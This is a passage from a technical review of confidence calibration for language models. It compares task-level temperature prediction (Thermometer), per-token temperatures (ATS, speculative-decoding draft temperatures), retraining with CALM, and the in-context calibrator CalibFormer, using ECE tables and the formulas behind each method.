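6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 5,000 rounds, saving a copy of the network every 50 rounds after an initial period. Keep the copy with the lowest loss on the validation parts.

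Thermometer does not use the new task to choose its final copy, whereas the 2021 speaker verification backend needed labelled data from outside its training domains for this choice.

For a language model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the network has about six million parameters. Three separate branches each reduce the embedding to one number, and a last layer combines the three numbers into a temperature. The final step applies the softplus function, $\log(1+e^u)$, which is always positive, so the temperature can't be zero or negative as it could with a linear function.

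The exact architecture mattered little as long as it was non-linear. The chosen design had an average ECE of 0.078, a shallower network 0.079 and a deeper one 0.075, while a linear function had 0.102. In Yu and colleagues' microscope experiments, flexible functions hardly improved on a linear one, but they had only four source temperatures to learn from, whereas Thermometer had 56 source tasks.

### How many unlabelled questions a new task needs

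For a new task, Thermometer averages the network's outputs over the $N$ prompts at hand and uses the result $\hat\tau$ for every question. If $N$ is small, this average may differ from the network's average over all the questions that the task could contain. Shen and colleagues bound the difference with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. If the outputs lie between 0 and $C$ and have variance at most $V$, then with probability at least $1 - 2/N^2$,

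$$\bigl|\hat\tau - \mathbb{E}[\psi_\theta(\phi(x))]\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{4C\log N}{3N} + 2\sqrt{\frac{V\log N}{N}}.$$

(The published lemma has $\sqrt{2}$ in place of the 2 before the root, because its proof omits a factor of 2 in Bernstein's inequality.) If the calibration error changes by at most $L$ per unit of temperature, it changes by at most $L$ times this bound.

If the outputs never exceed 3 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound is 0.27 for 128 prompts and 0.06 for 1,533. The typical error with 128 prompts would be about 0.03, so the bound is very loose. It also covers only the error from using a limited number of prompts. If the network has learned the wrong relation between embeddings and temperature, more prompts bring the average closer to a wrong value.

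Very few prompts were enough. On the exam questions, average ECE was 0.081 when a single prompt set the temperature, 0.074 with 16 prompts and 0.078 with 128, and these differences are within noise. The trained network must therefore give fairly similar outputs for questions from the same exam, unlike the extreme solution in the example of A and B. Thermometer could then work almost as well on the first question of a new task as it does with a batch of prompts.

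### Free-form answers as yes/no questions

When a model answers in its own words, it can express the same answer in many different sentences, so the probability of any one sentence is a poor measure of confidence. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem with a second prompt, in which they give the model the original question and its answer and ask whether the answer is correct, with A for yes and B for no. The next token is again a choice between letters, so Thermometer can calibrate it as it would any multiple-choice answer.

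For the training labels, an answer counts as correct if it shares at least one word with the reference answer. This lenient rule avoids marking a good answer wrong because it has extra words, but it would also accept "Treaty of Versailles" where the reference is "Treaty of Paris". Calibration against these labels therefore doesn't guarantee calibration against a human reader's judgement.

The yes/no format imposes two further limits. The confidence is in the model's judgement of its answer, so a firm "no" about a wrong answer counts as a confident correct prediction. A temperature also can't turn a "yes" into a "no", so it can't change how often the model judges its own answers correctly, which for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B was between 70.5% and 88.7% of the time on six sets of questions. If the model says "yes" with probability 0.9 to a group of answers and only 40% of them are right, even a very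 high temperature lowers that probability only to about 0.5, which is still ten percentage points too high.

### Results with one task left out

The main tests used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and three benchmarks:

- **MMLU** has 57 exams in subjects from anatomy to professional law, with four options per question.
- **BIG-bench** is a large and varied collection of language tasks. The researchers used the 23 multiple-choice tasks with more than a thousand training questions.
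- **MRQA** consists of reading comprehension questions with free-form answers. Six of its datasets served as source tasks and six others as new tasks.

On MMLU and BIG-bench, each task in turn was the new one, and the others were source tasks. The pooled temperature came from the same source tasks, so it can be compared directly with Thermometer's. The researchers repeated everything five times and averaged ECE over the new tasks, so errors in different tasks couldn't cancel. They also tested Google's FLAN-T5-XL, which has three billion parameters and a different architecture. ECE is noisy in small tasks, so the last column of the table gives the same share computed from NLL, which needs no bins.

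| Benchmark and model | Uncalibrated | Pooled temperature | Thermometer | Target-fitted temperature | Share of gap closed | Share by NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2 | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 72% | 69% |
| MRQA, LLaMA-2 | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 14% | 25% |
| BIG-bench, LLaMA-2 | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 | −7% | −10% |
| MMLU, FLAN-T5 | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 43% | 32% |
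| BIG-bench, FLAN-T5 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 55% | 69% |

On MMLU with LLaMA-2, Thermometer clearly beat the pooled temperature, and it improved on the uncalibrated model in all 57 exams. Its ECE may overstate its miscalibration, because the exams average only about 250 questions each. At that size, if confidences were spread evenly over seven of the ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of nearly 0.06. Most of the 0.062 that remains with a temperature fitted on the target exam may therefore be noise.

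The pooled temperature was already a strong baseline, removing between 37% and 63% of the uncalibrated ECE. On MMLU with LLaMA-2, it did far better than methods that need no source tasks. Asking the model to state its confidence in words gave an ECE of 0.315, worse than no calibration, and averaging its probabilities over reordered answer options gave 0.196.

The other LLaMA-2 results show little or no gain over the pooled temperature. On MRQA, Thermometer had the lower ECE on four of the six new datasets, but the average difference of 0.006 is within the noise. Averaging over reordered options did about as well there, with an ECE of 0.067, and required no training. On BIG-bench, Thermometer and the pooled temperature were practically tied.

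Thermometer did better with FLAN-T5 on BIG-bench, where it beat the pooled temperature on 20 of 23 tasks. Both models had about the same ECE with temperatures fitted to the target task, but with the pooled temperature FLAN-T5 had an ECE of 0.121 and LLaMA-2 had 0.087. The best temperature therefore probably varies more between tasks for FLAN-T5, so a method that distinguishes between tasks has more error to correct. Yu and colleagues' large gains also came where the pooled temperature worked badly.

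### Why a new exam is an easier kind of novelty

All 57 MMLU exams use the same prompt format and the same four answer letters, and many subjects overlap. When professional law is the new task, the source tasks still include international law and jurisprudence, and when college biology is new, they include high school biology. Predicting a temperature for a new exam is therefore mostly interpolation, in the looser sense of the word, because the network can do well by recognising roughly what a question is about and how difficult it looks, then using a temperature that suited similar exams.

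BIG-bench tasks include doing arithmetic, filling in a missing phrase in a conversation, and recognizing a digit drawn with typed characters. They also differ in the number of answer options, which changes what a given logit margin means for confidence. Many of these tasks have no close match among the 22 source tasks. In MRQA, the new datasets contain different kinds of questions and text from the source datasets, including text from biomedical articles and school textbooks.

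MRQA also provides only six source tasks, which is probably too few. When Shen and colleagues varied the number of source exams on MMLU, average ECE fell sharply between five and ten exams, then more slowly but steadily up to all 56, so more exams might have helped.

With FLAN-T5, however, Thermometer closed a larger share of the gap on BIG-bench than on MMLU. A more varied benchmark makes the right temperature harder to predict, but a single temperature also fits its tasks less well. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the language model.

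### One temperature per task or per question

Shen and colleagues also used the network's output for each question as that question's temperature, instead of averaging the outputs over the task. Averaging was slightly but consistently better on MMLU. This fits the result with a single prompt, which also made the predicted temperature only slightly less accurate.

The training loss depends on the network's average output over 128 questions, so it doesn't reward the network for identifying which questions in an exam are harder and deserve less confidence. Differences between its outputs within one exam are mostly by-products of training, and averaging removes them. Training with batches of a single question, which does apply the loss to individual outputs, gave an average ECE of 0.083. This is higher than with batches of 128, but the difference is within the noise. The test also still averaged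 the outputs over many questions, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a network designed to set a separate temperature for each question could do better.

### Transfer to other benchmarks and larger models

A network trained on BIG-bench also improved calibration on MMLU, and one trained on MMLU improved it on BIG-bench. This is a harder test than leaving out one exam, because no source task comes from the same benchmark as the new task. The network typically did better than a pooled temperature transferred the same way. This is somewhat surprising for LLaMA-2, given that Thermometer had no advantage when its source and new tasks all came from BIG-bench.

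A temperature predicted from a small model can also calibrate a larger one. The small model processes the prompts, the network predicts a temperature from the small model's embeddings, and the larger model's logits are divided by that temperature. Temperatures from LLaMA-2-Chat 7B improved the calibration of the 13 and 70 billion parameter versions, and those from FLAN-T5-XL improved the calibration of two related models with 11 and 20 billion parameters. The largest model therefore doesn't have to be run over all the source tasks. This can work only if models in a family need similar temperatures for the same task, which is plausible because they are trained similarly.

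### About thirty labelled questions do as well

Thermometer is most useful when labels are hard to obtain. On MMLU, its network was trained on 56 labelled exams and then predicted a temperature for a new one. This temperature was better than one fitted on labelled questions from the new exam when there were fewer than about 30 such questions, and worse when there were more. Tu and colleagues similarly found that 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit a temperature for models that combine images and text.

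Someone with one important task would probably find it simpler and safer to label 30 questions, because they can also use the labels to check whether the calibration works. Thermometer makes more sense for a service that receives many small tasks from its users and can't label any of them. It adds only about 0.5% to the running time. The break-even point would probably be lower for the tasks in MRQA and BIG-bench, where LLaMA-2 gained less from Thermometer, but Shen and colleagues measured it only on MMLU.

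### Newer language models

LLaMA-2 and FLAN-T5 are now old, and later research has mostly tested other methods on newer models instead of repeating these experiments. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, for example, excludes Thermometer from its comparison because Thermometer depends on one model's embeddings and is ambiguous for multi-token answers.

Newer models still need calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an uncalibrated ECE on MMLU of 0.107 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.257 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.247 for OLMo 2 7B, all instruction-tuned. The last two are close to LLaMA-2's 0.260. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports substantial overconfidence on mathematical and factual questions before its own calibration.

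The yes/no self-check looks less reliable on these models. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' tendency to affirm any answer that the prompt presents. For Llama 3.2 3B, the raw probability that its own answer was true had an ECE of 0.161. Comparing that probability with those the model gave to alternative answers reduced ECE to 0.065. In Tan and colleagues' tests on four sets of free-form questions, the ECE of the raw self-check ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for MRQA, because Tan and colleagues used a language model to judge correctness, which is a stricter test than one shared word. But errors of this size suggest that the models affirmed many wrong answers, and a temperature alone can't move the probability of a "yes" from above one half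 to below it.

Newer work sets a temperature without labels from any task. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduces DACA, a method that relies on a model usually being better calibrated before instruction tuning. DACA gives the original and tuned versions the same unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that makes the tuned model's probabilities match the original's. It uses only questions on which both versions choose the same answer, because when they disagree, the original gives the tuned model's answer a low probability, and matching that probability can make the temperature far too high.

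In Tan and colleagues' tests, DACA reduced ECE on MMLU to 0.047 for Llama 3.1, 0.070 for Qwen2.5 and 0.056 for OLMo 2. These values are lower than Thermometer's 0.078, but the language models differ. If DACA's ECE was computed over all of MMLU at once, it would also tend to be lower than an average over 57 small exams, because it would contain less noise and errors in different exams could cancel. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps the questions on which the original and tuned models disagree but gives them smaller weights, which depend on how strongly the original model and other pretrained models support the tuned model's answer. On medical and mathematical questions, it had a lower average ECE than the agreement-only method for nearly all the models tested.

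These methods need access to the original model, which companies often don't release, but they need no labelled source tasks. They are therefore alternatives to both the pooled temperature and Thermometer. Comparing them on the same models and tasks would show whether labelled source tasks still improve calibration.

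## A shared temperature against per-token temperatures in language models

Thermometer sets a temperature for each new task. Two other approaches need no information about the task. One uses the same temperature for all of a model's output, and the other sets a separate temperature for each token.

### A temperature of 2.5 for a chat model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for a single shared temperature. It studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The largest were well calibrated on many sets of lettered multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and BIG-bench. A version trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies people prefer, looked very badly calibrated. In a quick experiment, dividing its logits by the same temperature,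 2.5, largely repaired its calibration on all three evaluations tested.

A simple explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. If it did this by multiplying every logit by 2.5, dividing by 2.5 would restore the original model's probabilities on every task. The researchers mention a similar result on gender bias, where an RLHF model scored much like the original model at a lower temperature. But they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo. They also report the effect of the shared temperature as calibration curves instead of ECE values, so it is hard to tell how much a temperature fitted to each evaluation would have improved calibration further.

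Later training stages seem to add miscalibration. Tan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. The model's ECE was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after training on preferences and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. A temperature fitted on TriviaQA still lowered the final model's ECE to 0.029, but it is less clear that the same temperature would work on other datasets.

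### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single temperature suits text badly because the tokens that matter most are rare. In a long reply, only a few tokens may state an answer or a fact, and the rest are connecting language. These two kinds of token can differ as much as domains A and B in the earlier example. If 95% of tokens behaved like A and 5% like B, the pooled temperature would be 1.07, and confidence on the B-like tokens would still be 25 points too high.

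Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS) therefore predicts a temperature for each token:

1. Run the language model over the prompt and reply, and keep its last-layer embedding at every position.
2. Feed these embeddings to a small added network, the head. It is one transformer layer of the same design as the language model's own layers, so it can also use the embeddings of earlier tokens. It outputs one number $u_t$ for position $t$.
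3. Divide all logits at that position by the temperature $T_t = e^{-u_t}$.

The exponential keeps the temperature positive. Xie and colleagues trained the head on Alpaca GPT-4, a varied set of instructions with high-quality replies. They used a loss called selective smoothing, which depends on whether the model's favourite token is the one that comes next in the reply:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log p_y & \text{if the favourite token is the correct token } y,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in V}\log p_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

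where $V$ is the vocabulary. When the model is right, the loss rewards confidence. When it is wrong, the loss is lowest if all tokens are equally probable, which pushes the temperature up.

The weight $\alpha$ controls how cautious the result is. Suppose the favourite token is right with probability $a$, and the other tokens share the remaining probability equally. With a large vocabulary, the loss is then smallest at a confidence of

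$$p^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}.$$

The best confidence equals $a$ when $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Xie and colleagues chose. For $a = 0.8$, it would be 0.97 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.73 with $\alpha = 0.6$. Real probabilities are less even than this calculation assumes, so the loss does not guarantee calibration even with $\alpha = 0.5$.

### Results on three unseen benchmarks

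Xie and colleagues compared ATS with a single temperature fitted on the same Alpaca data. They tested both methods on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. For free-form answers, confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The table gives ECE.

| Model | Benchmark | Uncalibrated | Single temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
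| Llama 2 Chat 7B | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen Chat 7B | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

ATS had a lower ECE than the single temperature in all nine rows, and in seven of them its ECE was about half as large or less. The gains on TriviaQA were small for two of the three models. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, ATS had a worse Brier score on TriviaQA than the single temperature, 0.200 against 0.185.

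Much of the gain may come from the loss function. The single temperature was fitted with ordinary cross-entropy, not selective smoothing. When Xie and colleagues also trained the ATS head with cross-entropy, the smaller Llama's ECE on MMLU was 0.226, which is 0.044 lower than with a single temperature. Changing the loss to selective smoothing lowered ECE by another 0.101. They explain that training with cross-entropy can cause the head to raise confidence on tokens that the model gets wrong. But selective smoothing could also reduce overconfidence when used to fit a single temperature, and they don't report testing this.

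The design of the head mattered less. On MMLU, ECE was 0.140 with a linear head, 0.132 with a small multilayer network and 0.125 with the transformer layer. Changing $\alpha$ had a larger effect. ECE fell from 0.197 at 0.1 to 0.113 at 0.6. Xie and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.5 because higher values began to do worse on TriviaQA. The test benchmarks therefore influenced this setting, although every value tried beat the single temperature on MMLU.

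### Varied data without domain labels

Alpaca GPT-4 covers many kinds of instruction but has no domain labels, so ATS can't weight domains equally or hold one out to test how well the head transfers, as Thermometer did with whole tasks.

Fitting on data similar to the new task may matter as much as using a separate temperature for each token. In the Thermometer experiments, a single temperature fitted on pooled data from other MMLU exams gave the same Llama 2 7B model an ECE of 0.119, slightly below the 0.125 that ATS reached when fitted on Alpaca. The prompts differed, but the measure favoured ATS because Xie and colleagues calculated its ECE with all subjects in the same bins, where errors can cancel, while the Thermometer figure is an average over separate exams.

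Kadavath and colleagues tested the value of varied sources more directly, with a different kind of predictor. They added an output to their largest model and fine-tuned it to predict, from a question alone, how often it would answer correctly. They based the training labels on 30 sampled answers to each question. One version trained only on TriviaQA, and another also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that neither version had trained on, the Brier score was 0.200 with TriviaQA alone and 0.121 with the added sources. However, the first version was mostly underconfident on these problems and the second overconfident, so more varied training improved the predictions without calibrating them. Some of the improvement may come from the arithmetic training, which is close to what GSM8K requires.

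### When one temperature beats ATS

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found a single temperature more reliable than ATS. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed confidence in seven ways, the simplest being the share of answers in the largest group. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and SQuAD (questions about a given passage).

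A single fitted temperature generally gave better calibrated confidence than ATS, and in most cases it also separated right answers from wrong ones better. For Qwen2.5 7B on SQuAD, with confidence based on group sizes, the AUROC was 0.780 with a single temperature and 0.579 with ATS, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA the scores were closer, at 0.853 and 0.843. A single temperature can affect this separation because it changes which answers the model samples.

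Xie and colleagues think a single temperature fails because filler words dominate its fit. Lamb and colleagues think ATS, the per-token method, fails because it lowers its loss by adjusting the temperature on filler, while a single temperature has to reflect the uncertainty of the whole answer.

The difference in source data could explain why the two findings differ. Alpaca replies can be long and contain a lot of filler, whereas Lamb and colleagues fitted their calibrators on short answers, where most tokens matter. They also fitted a new calibrator for each dataset, on a separate part of it. Their results therefore support using a single temperature on questions from the dataset it was fitted on, but don't show which method would transfer better from Alpaca to an unseen benchmark.

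### Temperatures for draft tokens

How much could per-token temperatures gain at best? Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, measured this for a technique that speeds up large language models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. If the small model gives token $x$ the probability $q(x)$ and the large model gives it $p(x)$, the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token is

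$$\sum_x \min\bigl(p(x), q(x)\bigr) = 1 - \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

Acceptance is therefore highest when the two sets of probabilities match. Draft models tended to be underconfident compared with the large models, so a draft temperature below 1 helped. Liu and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on eight benchmarks of maths, programming and chat. For most pairs, using one draft temperature for all tasks increased the number of tokens produced per check by about 5% to 10%. Choosing a separate temperature for each task added very little.

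They then replayed saved text to compare other ways of setting the temperature. The "ideal" row in the table uses the best of six temperatures for each token, chosen using the large model's probabilities. The figures are estimated tokens per check, so higher is better.

| Draft temperature | GPT-OSS-120B with EAGLE-3 | GPT-OSS-120B with DFlash | Qwen3.6-35B with DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07 | 3.63 | 4.07 |
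| One per task | 3.51 | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Learned head, one per token | 3.51 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Ideal, one per token | 4.06 | 4.76 | 4.92 |

The ideal temperatures would have more than doubled the gain from a single temperature. But the learned heads, small networks that predict each temperature from the draft model's internal state, achieved at most 5% of that extra gain. Giving the heads information from the large model's previous check made little difference. Heads that chose only between temperatures of 0 and 1 did worse than a single temperature.

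The ideal overstates what a head can achieve, since no head has access to the large model's probabilities in advance. The equivalent in confidence calibration would be a calibrator with advance access to labels showing which answers were right. Part of its advantage over a real calibrator would come from differences that no calibrator could predict from the input.

This task also differs from calibrating answers because the aim is to match another model's probabilities, whether or not that model's tokens are correct, and the usual error is underconfidence. Liu and colleagues trained a separate head for each task and tested it on that same task, so unseen domains did not cause the failure. The failure shows that a large possible gain from per-token temperatures can be very hard to learn, but it doesn't refute ATS.

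One temperature worked across all eight benchmarks, which is more relevant to new domains. As with zero-shot CLIP, the miscalibration seems to depend mainly on the model and vary little between tasks. Three draft models that DeepSeek had trained for Qwen3-14B were already close to it, and the best shared temperature improved them by at most 2%.

### Refitting the temperature or retraining the model

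Question answering seems to need more adjustment for each dataset. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, so each dataset needs its own. They fitted temperatures for four chat models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other sources. They also fitted temperatures on separate questions from the same collection. The table compares both with CALM, their method for retraining the model.

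| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca | Target-fitted temperature | Share of gap closed by CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | gap too small |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 88% |

These results strongly support refitting the temperature. The Alpaca temperature made calibration worse for two of the four models, while refitting brought ECE below 0.06 for all four. For Llama, the Alpaca temperature was probably below 1, which would have raised the confidence of a model that was already overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. But the Alpaca temperature worked almost perfectly for OLMo, so the need for refitting varies between models.

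CALM is meant for cases where refitting is impossible. Jin and colleagues suggest that even if no single temperature suits a given model on every dataset, there may be an equally capable model for which one does. They therefore train the model and its calibrator together. They also replace the single temperature with a separate scale and shift for every token $y$ in the vocabulary:

$$f_{\alpha,\theta}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(z_y(x)/\tau_y + l_y\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(z_j(x)/\tau_j + l_j\bigr)},$$

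where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\alpha$ for all the scales $\tau_y$ and shifts $l_y$. The training problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_\alpha\ \text{average entropy of } f_{\alpha,\theta} \text{ on held-out inputs}, \quad \text{where } \theta \text{ minimises the training loss for that } \alpha.$$

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable, so the outer problem lowers confidence and needs no labels. The inner problem keeps the model accurate. Solving it exactly at every step would be far too slow, so each round of CALM uses an approximation:

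1. Hold $\alpha$ fixed and take a few ordinary training steps, to estimate how much the training loss could still fall.
2. Compute one direction that raises entropy and another that reduces this remaining loss.
3. Move $\alpha$ and $\theta$ along the first direction, adding some of the second if the first doesn't reduce the remaining loss fast enough.

Higher entropy lowers confidence even where confidence is already accurate. Jin and colleagues expect an overconfident model to become well calibrated before it becomes underconfident, but the entropy objective does not identify that point. For each method, they chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level.

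CALM came much closer to the target-fitted temperature than the Alpaca temperature did for three of the models, but it did worse for OLMo. It also reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's from 66.8% to 64.5%, which a temperature can't do. Results for Mistral and Llama varied considerably between repeated runs, so their shares in the table are uncertain.

The results don't support the idea that a retrained model needs only one temperature. When Jin and colleagues replaced the separate scales and shifts with a single temperature, Mistral's ECE was 0.314, worse than with the ordinary Alpaca temperature. CALM's success therefore depends on the larger calibrator, and apparently on training it together with the model. Xie and colleagues had fitted similar scales and shifts to Llama 2 7B without retraining it, and its ECE on MMLU rose from 0.298 to 0.324.

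In a test with free-form answers, Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, and tested on TriviaQA. CALM lowered average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. This comparison doesn't include a temperature fitted on PopQA, so it doesn't show whether retraining was worth the effort.

### How much a temperature loses between question sets

Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures on one dataset of free-form questions and tested them on the others, using TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and WebQuestions. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was on average 0.089 higher with a temperature fitted on another dataset than with one fitted on the same dataset. The largest increase for any of their three models was 0.216.

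They attribute the loss to differences in accuracy between the datasets. Before calibration, Llama's ECE was 0.173 on TriviaQA but 0.526 on SQuAD, so the two datasets needed very different corrections.

BaseCal-Proj, the paper's own method, did almost as well when it was fitted on one dataset and used on another. It learns a linear map from the chat model's last-layer embeddings to those of the original model, before any chat training. The original model's output layer then turns the mapped embeddings into probabilities, and the average probability of the answer's tokens is the confidence. Fitting the map requires questions but not their correct answers, so the map can't adapt to the chat model's accuracy on one dataset.

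BaseCal-Proj was more stable than temperature scaling, but it wasn't better calibrated. Its average ECE for Llama across the four datasets was about 0.20, wherever its training questions came from. A temperature averaged 0.06 on the dataset it was fitted on and about 0.15 on the others, an increase of 0.089. The uncalibrated average was 0.38, so a temperature fitted on a different dataset still removed more than half of the error, though fitting it required labelled answers from that dataset. Tan and colleagues fitted each temperature on a single dataset, so the tests don't show whether pooling three datasets would work better on the fourth.

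### Transfer between datasets with similar bias

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives a more specific account of when a calibrator transfers. It defines a dataset's bias as average confidence minus accuracy. In one set of tests, three language models rated how confident each answer sounded, based on wording such as "probably" or "I believe". A curve fitted on one dataset corrected the ratings, and another model then rewrote the answers to match the corrected ratings. Unlike a temperature, the curve has a shift as well as a scale, so it can move confidence across 50%.

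The table shows how much the calibration error of the wording fell, averaged over five models.

| Calibrator fitted on | Bias of that dataset | Reduction on SQuAD 2.0 | Reduction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.9 points | 21% | 12% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.5 points | 43% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 36.0 points | 47% | 40% |

SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA have similar biases, and a calibrator fitted on either one worked about as well on the other as a calibrator fitted on that other dataset. The calibrator fitted on MMLU, where the bias was small, corrected too little on both. Across all pairs of datasets and three ways of measuring confidence, calibrators generally transferred worse, relative to one fitted on the test dataset, when the two datasets' biases differed more.

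With only three datasets, this is a tendency, not a reliable rule. When the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, the bias was almost the same on MMLU (22.5 points) and TruthfulQA (22.9), and higher on SQuAD 2.0 (27.8). Yet the calibrator fitted on SQuAD 2.0 reduced the error on TruthfulQA by 61%, while the one fitted on MMLU reduced it by 38% and TruthfulQA's own by 42%.

The bias of a new dataset is also unknown until someone labels some of its answers, and they could use those labels to fit a temperature directly. Without labels, a rough guess at the model's accuracy could still help in choosing a source dataset of similar difficulty.

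## CalibFormer: one calibrator for new models and new classification tasks

People often give a language model a new task by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. The model picks up the task from these examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, a prompt might list ten customer messages, each followed by its category, and then an eleventh for the model to classify. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (October 2026), Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal use the same labelled examples to calibrate the model's answer. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small transformer trained once on several models and tasks and then applied unchanged to others.

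More examples usually make the model more accurate, but they don't reliably improve its calibration. On When2Call, a test of whether a model uses tools at the right times, ECE rose as the prompt grew longer, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### The examples as a record of past performance

A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so just before each example's label, it assigns a probability to every possible label based only on the preceding text. Comparing these predictions with the labels in the prompt shows how confident the model was and how often it was right on these few examples.

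Such a record can distinguish domains whose logits look the same, such as A and B. With ten labelled examples in the prompt, the model would get 8.8 right on average in A and 6.2 in B. A calibrator that was given the two possible accuracies and weighted them by this count would cut per-domain ECE from 13 points to 5.9, closing 55% of the gap.

A temperature fitted to the ten examples alone would reach only 9.3 points, because ten answers are a noisy sample. If the model happened to get all ten right, the fit would push its confidence to almost 1. The ten answers are more useful to a calibrator that has learned from other tasks which accuracies are plausible.

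An earlier method, from *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025), also uses the sequence of examples. A small recurrent network takes as input the model's "surprise" at each label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. The network then adjusts the class probabilities, mainly to improve accuracy. Dhar and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it needs a fixed number of classes and separate training for each model and task.

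### Five features that don't mention the task

CalibFormer receives five numbers at each position $t$ in the sequence of examples:

1. $p^{(1)}_t$, the model's confidence.
2. $p^{(2)}_t$, the second-highest probability it gives any label.
3. $r_t$, which is 1 if the model's prediction for the previous example was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. $g_t$, the probability the model gave to the previous example's correct label.
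5. $\ell_t = (1-g_t)^2$, the squared error of that probability.

The first position has no previous example, so the last three features take the neutral values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25.

Suppose a model sorts messages into billing, delivery and other. It labels the first example correctly, with a probability of 0.70. It labels the second as delivery with a probability of 0.90, but the correct label is billing, which it gave 0.06. It labels the third correctly, with a probability of 0.80. The fourth message is the new one.

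| Position | $p^{(1)}$ | $p^{(2)}$ | $r$ | $g$ | $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 4 (new message) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The mistake on the second message appears in the third row. The last row gives CalibFormer the model's record so far, which is two correct answers in three attempts with an average confidence of 0.80, and its current confidence of 85%. The table doesn't show that the messages are about billing or delivery. Because the features describe the model's behaviour, not its input, they have the same form for any text, any number of labels and any model whose probabilities are available.

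Some labels consist of several tokens or share a first token, such as "card arrived" and "card declined". For these, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, counting only continuations that lead to a valid label. This takes extra runs of the model.

### From the record to a confidence

CalibFormer has 12 transformer layers, each with a width of 64, and 0.61 million parameters in total. At each position it can use the features up to that point but not the later ones. Its output $\hat c_t$ is the probability that the model's prediction at position $t$ is correct. With $a_t = 1$ for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss for a prompt with $k$ examples is

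$$L = -\sum_{t=6}^{k+1}\bigl[a_t\log\hat c_t + (1-a_t)\log(1-\hat c_t)\bigr].$$

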